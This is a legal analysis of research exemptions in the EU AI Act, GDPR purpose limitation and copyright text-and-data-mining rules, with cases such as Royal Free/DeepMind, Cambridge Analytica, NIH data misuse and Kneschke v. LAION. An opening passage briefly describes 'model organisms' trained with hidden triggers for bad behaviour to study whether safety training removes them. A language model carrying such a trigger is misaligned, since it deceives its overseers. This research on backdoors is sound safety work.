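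Applied to AI, these two tests would exempt some internal work. One example is a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to study whether safety training removes it. Another is a model built for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what calculations a neural network performs. OpenAI trained some models for this purpose with an older design and most of their weights forced to zero, which made them easier to understand but of little use as products. Pistillo also mentions a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute used to simulate the movements of a fruit fly.

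By contrast, he classes work that improves AI capabilities, products or how they are trained as product-oriented. This would include a training procedure that repairs weaknesses in current systems. It would also include a better way to reduce idle time on AI chips, even if the engineers published their method in a scientific journal.

The comparison with chemicals helps less than it seems to, because the one-tonne limit has no agreed equivalent in AI, and any limit on scale would exclude very large scientific projects. Without such a limit, the exemption depends only on purpose. His clearest examples then become less clear, because a company that discovers which kind of safety training removes a hidden trigger will presumably want to use it on its products.

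The AI Act's research exemption would be wider if courts interpreted research as the GDPR does. Under the GDPR's preamble, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded research, with no limit on scale. The definition that legislators are now negotiating for the GDPR could therefore influence the AI Act too, although courts don't have to use the same meaning in both.

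### How companies might exploit the exemptions

Yew and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to predict how companies will respond to the Act. In their three-tier taxonomy of avoision, a company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, fit its work into an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties. They include a tactic only if it is arguably lawful, contrary to the Act's aims, and profitable. They support these predictions with analogies from other fields, not with documented cases of companies abusing the AI Act.

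For the research exemption, they imagine a company that takes the benefit and gives nothing back. It might publish no results, or publish them without the code others would need to repeat the work. It might also use the promise of open-ended research to attract leading scientists whom start-ups want to hire, and patent their discoveries. Once its competitors had fallen behind, it could turn the work into a product and give up the exemption, since it would by then be rich enough to comply.

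Several of these tactics would fail if Pistillo is right that product-oriented work never qualifies. Yew and colleagues, however, start from the view that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They also argue that exempt researchers should share their results, but Article 2(6) does not require it. Even if Pistillo is right, a company with a strictly scientific project could keep every result secret and remain exempt.

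The exemption for open-source AI depends on a system's licence, which anyone can read, rather than on its purpose. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. Providers of open general-purpose models get a partial exemption, which they lose if the model poses systemic risk.

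The predicted abuse here is "open-washing". A company could release a model so large that almost nobody else can afford to run it, or leave out the documentation and safety tools that make it usable. Yew and colleagues also point out that giving a model away can be a commercial strategy, because outside programmers then improve technology that fits the company's own products, and rivals find it harder to charge for their models. A condition based on an observable fact is easier to check than one based on purpose, but a company may still meet it without providing the public benefit legislators intended.

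### The researchers' complaint

Academic researchers have the opposite concern. In their position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Wernick and Meding argue that the exemptions are too narrow for normal academic work. Their claim that publishing a model may void the research exemption rests on the wording of Article 2(6), which mentions developing a system and putting it into service, but not placing it on the market.

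The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, document its data handling and guard against cyberattacks. These duties could be a serious burden for a small research group. A doctoral student who has moved on to another job, for example, is unlikely to maintain a risk-management system for an old paper. An open-source licence would not remove these duties, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems.

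The strongest reply is that placing on the market requires a commercial activity, and a student who uploads a model is not doing business. EU guidance on product rules does not normally treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial, but it accepts that non-profit organisations can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product. Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading of "commercial activity" because the Act also protects fundamental rights and covers public bodies. They argue that a narrow reading would exclude many of the public institutions the Act was meant to regulate.

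That last step is doubtful. A public body that uses a system in its own work puts it into service, so the Act can apply without treating every free upload as commerce. The complaint also applies only to regulated kinds of AI, such as high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and the paper accepts that universities are an unlikely priority for enforcement. Still, the uncertainty may lead a cautious university lawyer to advise against publication long before any authority takes an interest.

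To reduce the risk, the position paper suggests that researchers could publish only a model's weights rather than a complete system, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. Even adding a simple user interface or an online demonstration may turn a model into a system. Researchers could also state that the intended purpose is scientific research, or write this into the licence. But a general-purpose model restricted to research would no longer count as open source, so researchers could lose the open-source exemption while trying to keep the research exemption.

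Together, the two criticisms show that the exemption creates a strange incentive to keep scientific models secret. A company that does so may stay exempt, while a university that shares a similar model may lose its exemption.

### Four cases

**A laboratory-only model.** A university group trains a small model with a hidden trigger, tests whether safety training removes it, and deletes the model after writing the paper. This is the easiest case because the group developed and used the model only for science, and the work meets both tests that Pistillo takes from REACH. A company's research team could claim the same exemption for the same experiment, but its claim would be weaker if the team had promised in its project plan to improve the company's next product.

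If a biology department subscribes to a commercial chatbot to summarise papers, the Act still covers the chatbot because its developer built it to sell. Under Recital 25, systems that were not built specifically for research remain covered when they are used for it, so the department's scientific purpose does not change the developer's duties. It is less clear whether the Act covers a research assistant that the department builds on top of the commercial model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks this could mean that the new system is exempt even though the model inside it is not.

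A research model can lose its exemption when it is released. For example, an education researcher trains a model to mark essays and tests it on old, anonymous scripts. This work is exempt. The researcher then puts the model online with a page where teachers can try it. The page probably makes the model a system, and marking students' work is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. If the release also counts as commercial, the high-risk duties would apply once those rules take effect. A model that sorted pictures of galaxies would not face these duties, because astronomy is not on the list.

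**An internal coding model.** A large AI company gives its engineers a coding assistant that writes and tests the software for training its next model. Google DeepMind has described a similar tool, AlphaEvolve, which made Google's data centres and chip design more efficient and improved the training of the language models it runs on. While such a tool is in development, Article 2(8) exempts the work on it. Once engineers in the EU start using it in their daily work, the company has probably put it into service. Even if the company calls this research, Article 2(6) does not apply on Pistillo's reading, because the research is aimed at a product.

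Even then, the Act might impose few duties on the coding assistant itself, because writing software is not an Annex III use. The important duties would apply to the general-purpose model inside it. If that model posed systemic risk, the company would have to assess and reduce dangers that could include the model's ability to automate AI research. Whether it must do so before any public release depends on Recital 97 and on whether the work counts as science or product development, which the company is the first to decide.

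### California's different starting point

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, largely avoids this problem. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) contrasts this requirement with the EU's rules. Developers must also send summaries of these risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

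The law applies to these developers based on training computation and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. There is no general exemption for research, so the company with the coding assistant could not avoid the law by calling its work science. Most university groups fall outside the law because they train nothing nearly so large. The drawback is that the law does not cover smaller models, however dangerous their use, but does cover a very large scientific project if a company with enough revenue runs it.

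Even there, some duties still depend on purpose. A developer does not "deploy" a model, and so does not trigger the duties attached to deployment, if it gives an outsider access primarily to develop or evaluate the model. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, relied more on purpose in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes. That version excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were "engaging in academic research". An authority could easily have checked accreditation, but if a university had trained a frontier model with a commercial partner, the authority would also have had to decide how much of the work was academic.

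## How has purpose limitation for personal data been enforced and evaded?

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR restricts an organisation's use of personal data to the purposes it specified when it collected the data, and to compatible purposes. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaches it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

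Purposes have to be specific because a vague one would permit almost any use of the data. In a 2013 opinion on the directive that preceded the GDPR, Europe's privacy regulators wrote that "improving users' experience" and "future research" were usually too vague without more detail.

The ban on incompatible use allows a new purpose that differs from the old one, as long as the two are compatible. A Belgian mayor clearly breached the ban in October 2018 by sending a campaign message, the day before local elections, to residents whose email addresses came from correspondence about a planning matter. They complained, and the Belgian regulator fined the mayor €2,000. The residents knew about the misuse because they received the email, whereas people usually have no way to tell when a company uses their messages to train an AI model.

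### The compatibility test on one example

Suppose a broadband company wants to train a language model on two million messages that customers sent to its support team.

The company's managers should first check whether training is a new purpose. If the company told customers in its privacy notice, when they wrote, that it would use their messages to train support software, training is one of the original purposes and the managers can skip the test. A line about "improving our services" probably would not be enough.

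Article 6(4) lets the company change the purpose if the customers agree or a suitable EU or national law allows it, so the managers should check for either one next. If they find neither, they have to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The article lists five factors for them to consider, and the result depends heavily on what they plan to build.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | A tool that sorts messages for the support team | A general chatbot that the company licenses to others |
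|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both help to answer customers | Weak |
| Context, including the relationship with the customers | Customers would probably expect it | Customers only wanted a fault repaired |
| Nature of the data | Mostly routine, though some messages mention illness or debt | The same |
| Consequences for the customers | A message may go to the wrong team | The chatbot may repeat private details to strangers |
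| Safeguards | The company removes names and restricts access | The company removes names but cannot control later use |

The GDPR doesn't say how to weigh these factors and allows others, so two careful lawyers could disagree. Still, the sorting tool would probably pass and the general chatbot would probably fail. A support chatbot is harder to judge if its outside supplier may also use the messages to improve other products, because compatibility may then depend on a contract clause that no customer has seen.

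Even if the new use is compatible, the company must tell customers about it before starting and follow the rest of the GDPR, including its limits on how long it can keep data. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, broke those limits. After a server fault in 2018, it copied customer data into a test database and failed to delete the copy. In 2019 a well-meaning hacker got into the database, which held data on about 322,000 people, and told the company. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving subscribers, but that Digi could not keep the copy after it finished that work. The question of how long Digi could keep the data was easier to settle, because a court can establish when tests ended without asking what anyone intended.

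The company applies the compatibility test itself, and nobody has to approve the result. It must record its purposes and be able to show a regulator that it complies. This gives an investigator documents to start from, but a regulator first needs a reason to investigate.

### What the word "research" changes

The managers could try to avoid the five factors by calling the chatbot project scientific research. Under Article 5(1)(b), reuse for research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if it meets the conditions in Article 89. Researchers can also keep data longer, and can refuse to erase it if doing so would seriously impair the work. National laws may restrict other rights, such as the right to object.

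In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use no more data than they need, and must use data that no longer identify anyone if those are sufficient. Where the research allows it, they can replace names with codes (pseudonymisation). In a factsheet on its draft guidelines, the EDPB (2026) stresses that the flexibility depends on such safeguards, and that researchers have duties from when they design a project to when they store its data afterwards.

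An inspector can check most of these safeguards by looking at the files. The safeguards limit the harm if the research label is false, but they can't show whether it is true. For example, the broadband company could remove every name from the messages and still use them to build a product.

### How misuse came to light

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, Google's AI company. Together they were developing Streams, an app that warns clinicians when a patient may have an acute kidney injury. The trust handed over identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients and described the purpose as direct care, meaning the treatment of those patients. The description mattered because British hospitals can assume that patients agree to have their records shared for direct care. But the trust and DeepMind were still testing whether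 the app was safe, and clinicians were not yet treating anyone with it.

*New Scientist* revealed the agreement in April 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, concluded that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied before the GDPR. It found that patients would not reasonably have expected this use, and it was not persuaded that the tests needed 1.6 million records. The formal breaches were of fairness and proportionality, not purpose limitation. The trust paid no fine, but it had to establish a proper legal basis and commission an independent audit.

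The ICO could check the declared purpose against dates and numbers, much as the judges did in the whaling case. Streams did not enter clinical use until early 2017, and most of the 1.6 million patients had no kidney injury for it to detect. The trust may have been sincere, since a hospital could believe that testing a clinical app was part of caring for patients.

Between 2013 and 2019, more than 140 million users gave Twitter a phone number or email address after it told them this was for security, such as recovering a locked account. Twitter also used the details for advertising, by matching them to lists of phone numbers and email addresses that advertisers uploaded. It disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent.

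In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The United States has no general equivalent of purpose limitation, so the FTC relied on the ban on deceiving consumers and on a 2011 order that barred Twitter from misleading users about privacy. The payment equalled about 5% of Twitter's 2019 advertising revenue. Outsiders can't tell whether the misuse earned Twitter more than the settlement cost, because they don't know how much the phone numbers and email addresses added to six years of revenue.

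In 2018, computer scientists from Northeastern and Princeton universities caught Facebook doing much the same thing. They gave Facebook a phone number solely for secure login, and within weeks they could target that number using its advertising tools. They could test for the forbidden use because Facebook sold ad targeting as a service. A customer of the broadband company can't run a similar test because they have no access to its internal training data.

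In the Cambridge Analytica case, a Facebook personality quiz collected personal data for the declared purpose of academic research. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, launched the quiz in 2014, and about 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected. Kogan's private company passed data to the group that ran Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

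*The Guardian* reported the connection in December 2015. Facebook responded to the false declaration by removing the app and asking those involved to certify that they had deleted the data. They provided the certifications, which were also false. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy, went public in the *Observer* and the *New York Times*, and the *Times* reported that it had seen some of the raw data.

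The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the 1998 Act. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a wider FTC privacy case, which also covered the security phone numbers. The FTC separately ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms it had derived from them.

None of these cases began with a routine inspection. The sample is biased, because cases that regulators resolve quietly are rarely reported. But it suggests that a regulator's power to demand documents is most useful after someone else has noticed a problem, and fewer people are able to notice one inside a company's training pipeline.

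### Research-only health data

*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how a group of race researchers got around the US National Institutes of Health's (NIH) conditions for access to children's data. Health databases should be better protected, because applicants have to explain their purpose before they receive anything. The NIH requires applicants to be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have their institution's authorisation and describe their project. These conditions cover data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed more than 11,000 children, and from an earlier study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia.

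In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked for the Philadelphia data to study differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. A month earlier, a graduate student in the group had told him by email that this topic would be "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing the intelligence of races. NIH approved the request. In August 2019 the group published a paper unrelated to the declared topic, which claimed that people of mixed race with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably for genetic reasons.

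NIH ordered Pesta to stop work the next month. About a year later, while its investigation was still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever issued, and the university dismissed him the following year. Pesta denies misleading NIH, but the ABCD Study has said that the people named in the article gave misleading information in their request.

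The suspension did little to stop Pesta's collaborators, who had never had permission. Pesta told investigators that he had destroyed the data, but he could not rule out that the graduate student had copied them from his home computer. The group has used the children's data in at least 16 papers, which mainstream geneticists reject as biased and unscientific.

The published paper and the emails exposed the false purpose. Anyone at NIH could compare the paper with the application, but the emails, which showed intent, emerged only because Pesta sued his university. In one email, another member of the group wrote that analyses they never published would still let them "validate our beliefs privately". An unpublished analysis would have given NIH nothing to compare with the application, and the same would be true of a company's unpublished model.

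McIntire also reports at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which someone improperly released NIH genomic data, used them for an unapproved purpose or left them vulnerable to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, so there was roughly one recorded incident for every 1,500 approvals. The true rate is probably higher. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported that NIH could not properly monitor all the downloads and might be missing violations that researchers did not report.

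In 2024 a researcher in China obtained the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. An affiliation is much easier to verify than a purpose, since NIH could have asked the university, but requiring one protects data only if someone verifies it.

NIH now requires users to complete training and pass a knowledge test before they can see the data. This may prevent honest mistakes, but it will not stop an applicant who knows the rules and intends to break them. ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* also describes a new data platform with a stricter access process, but the organisers acknowledge in ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* that technical safeguards on access cannot prevent misuse in analysis and interpretation.

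British authorities had refused members of the same group access to the country's repository of genetic data because of who they were: "not bona fide researchers", as *The Guardian* reported in 2024. The group said it had obtained sensitive British health data anyway. If so, the refusal failed to keep the data from them because they could get it from someone else's copy.

In April 2026, de-identified data from UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic information on about half a million volunteers, was listed on commercial online platforms overseas. The listings are evidence that data left the control of approved researchers, but not that anyone lied in an application, since an honest team could have lost control of its copy.

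Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the case shows the limits of checking applicants only before they get access. He recommends ongoing oversight, including audit logs and secure research environments, and holding institutions responsible for what happens to the data later. In July 2026 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance on giving approved users access to genomic data.

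### When the data become a model

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so an organisation may be able to escape it by anonymising the data. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital where psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings for research. The hospital anonymises the recordings and uses them to train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech. It then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline.

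If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. It applies again when the insurer assesses a particular caller, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that applicants often have to consent or go without insurance. The insurer could also build the prediction into a larger risk model and never display or store it separately. Or the hospital could share the anonymised recordings for the insurer to train its own model.

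The gap is narrower than this example suggests. Voices are difficult to anonymize. The EDPB stated in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous either, since someone may be able to extract those data from it. Training on identifiable recordings is itself a use of personal data, which must fit the original purpose. Under the GDPR, consent that a person cannot realistically refuse may be invalid. The gap is clearest when a hospital trains an anonymous model that it intends to use for research, then decides years later to sell it.

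Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a real case close to the second route, UK Biobank's sharing of anonymised data with insurance companies, which the *Observer* reported in November 2023. UK Biobank defended the projects as legitimate health research, so the disagreement was partly about what counts as health research, which anonymising the data does not settle.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose purpose limitation for models. Their first rule would limit the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data were collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data are anonymous. They would also require developers to register a model with an authority if it could have a high-risk secondary use, whatever its main purpose.

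Part of this proposal would only add another declaration. An insurer could describe its model as a tool for directing callers to medical help, and an authority would still have to find out how the company actually used it. The proposal's example of an intended purpose, "medical care", is also vague enough to allow a favourable reading. Registration would give the authority a list of models to examine, but the list would omit models whose developers overlooked or denied the risk of reuse.

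The duty to prove the data's origin is more useful because it concerns the past. Consent forms and ethics approvals already exist by the time training starts, and the hospital and its patients may have copies that the insurer cannot alter. A company without these documents would be in breach even if nobody could prove what it intended. Nuclear inspectors can similarly report missing plutonium without knowing why it is missing. A sale is also easier to trace than a change of use inside one company, because it leaves a contract and a payment.

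The rule could also block good uses. Read literally, it is stricter than the GDPR, which permits compatible new purposes. A hospital might therefore be unable to adapt a depression model to study dementia. For a general-purpose model trained on billions of web pages, a developer could hardly establish why each author wrote or published the text, let alone find a single purpose that fits every page. The proposal therefore suits a hospital's specialised model much better than a large language model.

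The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify EU digital law, might have widened the gap. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the people concerned. Purpose limitation might then not have applied to an insurer holding coded hospital records without the key. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, strongly urged legislators to reject the change. In October 2026 the member states chose to keep the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). However, recent case law from the EU's Court of Justice is already partly in line with the Commission's proposal.

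### A definition of scientific research

The same package would define scientific research in the GDPR and make the label more useful to anyone reusing data. Reuse for research is now "not considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. The Commission's text would make it compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", according to the comparison of the two versions in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). The broadband company would then have a clear statutory basis for skipping the five factors if its project met the definition and it applied the safeguards.

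Under the Commission's broad definition, research could consist of applying existing knowledge "in novel ways", include technological development and demonstration, and serve a commercial interest. The EDPB and the Supervisor supported a single, clear definition in their February 2026 joint opinion on the package, announced in EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. They also recommended clarifying the Commission's wording, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

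The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, at first seemed to drop the definition. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 22 June the Council had restored a definition, in a stricter form, in its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of the position the member states adopted in October. The table compares this definition with the Commission's.

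| Element | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Required | Required | Only indirectly, because it is a motive |
| Contribution to knowledge | New knowledge, or a novel use of existing knowledge | New knowledge, or an addition to existing knowledge | Yes, if experts can see the results |
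| Systematic method | Not mentioned | Required | Yes, from a research plan and records |
| Ethical standards | Required | Required | Partly, from an ethics review where the field has one |
| Autonomy and independence | Not mentioned | Required | Partly, from contracts and rules on who can block publication |
| Verifiable and transparent results | Not mentioned | Required | Yes, but usually only after the researchers have used the data |
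| Commercial interest | Expressly allowed | Moved to the preamble, which allows commercial use of results | Not needed, since it does not disqualify a project |

Under the Commission's version, the broadband company could argue that its chatbot applies known techniques in a new way and will benefit the public, and an outsider would struggle to refute this. The Council draft would require the company to show a method and results that others can verify, and its preamble would require the company to support its claim with the "objective characteristics" of the work. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test to Japan's whaling programme.

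The draft still has a large loophole. Its preamble mentions publication only as one possible form of transparency and allows limits to protect trade secrets. A company might therefore share a short technical summary, keep the model and data secret, and claim to have met the requirement. How much an outsider could check would depend on how strictly regulators interpret "verifiable".

In its November reply, Science Europe welcomed the progress in the Council's position but asked for the definition to cover basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. It favours a definition based on methods, which is easier to check than one based on expected benefits. Exploratory work is harder to check, though, because its plans specify less that a regulator can compare with what happened.

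Members of the European Parliament have proposed other tests. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* describes an amendment from the Socialists and Democrats group that would require research to be "functionally separated" from commercial monetisation, tracking and profiling. This is easier to verify than a lack of commercial motives, because an inspector could look for separate staff, budgets and computer systems. But a company whose researchers and product engineers work on the same model would find it difficult to comply. Even a good definition of research in the GDPR might not apply in other laws, since Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* found a different definition in the package's changes to the Data Act, an EU law on access to data.

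Negotiations have moved slowly. *Digital Omnibus*, by the industry association AAVIT, reports that the member states postponed an agreement planned for June after a group led by Germany asked for more time. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that they settled their position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text.

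The member states would also confirm that companies can train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. People would keep the right to object. This would give AI developers less reason to call their work research. But a company that collected its data for another purpose would still have to show that training was compatible with that purpose, and calling the training research would remain the easiest way to do so.

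## Does a research purpose cover copyrighted data that companies later train on?

A research purpose can excuse the copies a research body makes, but not those a company makes afterwards. AI training always involves copying, because software has to download a photograph or an article before analysing it, and copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The two text and data mining (TDM) exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive remove that requirement, on different terms.

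| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| For what purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form if the work is online |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| How long may the copier keep the copies? | As long as research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |

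Both exceptions require lawful access, which includes paid subscriptions and material freely available online, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*. A publisher that sells journals to a university therefore cannot use the contract to stop the university's researchers from mining them. In *Articles 3-4*, a guide for libraries and open-access campaigners, White and Bogataj Jančič see the right to keep copies as the main difference between the exceptions.

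The lack of an opt-out is probably worth more to anyone collecting AI training data, and its value is growing. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied C4, a large collection of web text that many developers train on, and found that restrictions on crawlers had closed off more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources in a single year. A company that relies on Article 4 has to leave out any work with a valid opt-out, while a university can still copy it.

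To rely on Article 3 in the European Union, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a recognised public interest mission. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to its results. The copying must also be for scientific research, so the declared purpose still matters.

### One photograph among 5.85 billion

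LAION is a small non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for machine learning. In the second half of 2021, it took a list of image addresses and captions that came from Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2008. LAION's software downloaded each image, measured how well it matched its caption and discarded the poor matches. For the rest, it saved the address and caption but not the image. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion of these address-caption pairs.

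One of the downloads was a watermarked preview of a picture by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, from the website of a photo agency whose terms of use prohibited "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying that one picture, though the wider dispute was about billions of images.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) translates the judgment and comments on it. The court doubted that LAION could rely on Article 4, because the agency's ban was probably a valid opt-out even though it was written in ordinary English. It thought it contradictory to let developers use the exception to build ever better text-reading models without expecting them to use such models to read a notice. It did not decide the point, because it found that Article 3 protected LAION anyway. On the court's view,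 then, the download was probably lawful only because of its research purpose.

Kneschke argued that collecting data is not research, and that LAION's statutes described its aim as promoting research, not doing it. The judges replied that research includes preparatory steps towards later knowledge and does not have to succeed. LAION had published the dataset for free, making it available to AI researchers, and the judges inferred from this that it aimed at such knowledge. They considered it irrelevant whether LAION also developed its own models.

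This inference is generous. Free publication proves that scientists can use a dataset, but it doesn't prove that the dataset was built for them. LAION has better evidence of a research purpose. In *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning*, Cherti and colleagues (2022), several of whom belonged to LAION, used its data to measure how the performance of image-text models improves with more data and computing power. Their study needed billions of image-text pairs, whereas Japan could not explain to the International Court of Justice why its research needed 850 whales a year.

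The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. In its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court described creating the dataset as methodical, verifiable work aimed at gaining knowledge later, which counts as applied research. It also held that Article 4 protected LAION because the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) suggests that the judges added this second ground to make their decision harder to overturn.

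The ruling on opt-outs may not help anyone who downloads pictures today. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, Kneschke lost this point because he had not proved that software able to interpret a plain-language opt-out notice was widely available in 2021. The court left room for such a notice to count once software can read it reliably, as current language models arguably can.

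Lawyers also disagree about how much the judgment covers. Bird & Bird read it as extending Article 4 to the training of generative AI, whereas Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* points out that it does not settle liability for training a model on the dataset. The narrower reading fits better with the Federal Court of Justice's summary, which CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, published as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). According to that summary, comparing the image with its caption was already TDM, so the appeal judges did not need to decide whether later training was too.

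The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, raised the possibility of referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which could delay a final answer for a long time. The German court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

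### Why companies' later use did not defeat the research purpose

Companies have used LAION's data to train commercial image generators, including Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI released in August 2022. Kneschke argued that this use showed the dataset's real purpose.

The Regional Court separated three steps: building a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to make new pictures. When LAION built the dataset, nobody could foresee how well the training would work or what the finished models would produce, so the judges refused to let the legality of building it depend on a general intention to make new pictures later. They also held that whether research is commercial depends on the activity itself, and LAION was giving the dataset away. The appeal judges added that open-source work is by its nature available to everyone, including companies.

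This reasoning protects honest researchers. If someone else's later use could make the original copying unlawful, a university that published a dataset in 2021 might become liable for a product that another organisation launched in 2023. But the same reasoning also lets a research body keep the exemption when it expects companies to be the main users of its dataset, and even when it welcomes this.

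The companies do not inherit that protection. LAION-5B contains only links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself. Pesch treats this download as an act of copying separate from LAION's. The company is not a research organisation, so in the EU it must either get a licence or rely on Article 4, which requires it to respect valid opt-outs. A research body could not rely on Article 3 to publish the pictures themselves, because Article 3 permits copying and extraction but not publication.

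The scope of Article 4 is still uncertain. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. According to the summary of the judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, the exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training. The case is under appeal.

A year later, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice took a view more favourable to developers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he concluded that Article 4 usually permits training, as long as the developer does not take works from obviously illegal sources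 such as pirate sites. His opinion does not bind the Court, but the Court often follows such advice. If it does here, companies will need a research label only for works whose owners have opted out.

The gap is larger if the research body supplies a trained model instead of a dataset. A university could train an image generator under Article 3, ignoring every opt-out, and then pass the weights to a company, which would never download a picture itself. Whether the company infringes copyright may then depend on whether the weights contain copies of the works. A Munich court decided in 2026 that they can, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, while a British court had taken the opposite view in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). Training a model only to hand it to a company might also fail the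 test of non-commercial research, but a rightsholder would have to show that the university had planned this.

### Who controlled LAION?

Under German law, an organisation loses the research exception if it cooperates with a company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. This test is easier to apply than a test of motive because money, control and access leave records such as contracts, bank transfers, board minutes and download logs.

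As evidence, Kneschke noted that one of LAION's co-founders was head of machine learning operations at an AI company, that another member worked there as a research scientist, and that a company had supplied computing power. He also produced a 2021 chat in which a co-founder had allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller version of the dataset for $5,000.

The courts found this evidence insufficient. The Regional Court held that two members' jobs did not show that their employer controlled LAION's research. It did not decide what the chat meant or whether the company ever received early access, because Kneschke had not shown that the company had decisive influence. The appeal court agreed that donated computing power and a small payment are different from control over a research agenda. It also held that LAION members' jobs at companies such as Google and Stability AI matter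 only if the members exercise control on their employer's behalf.

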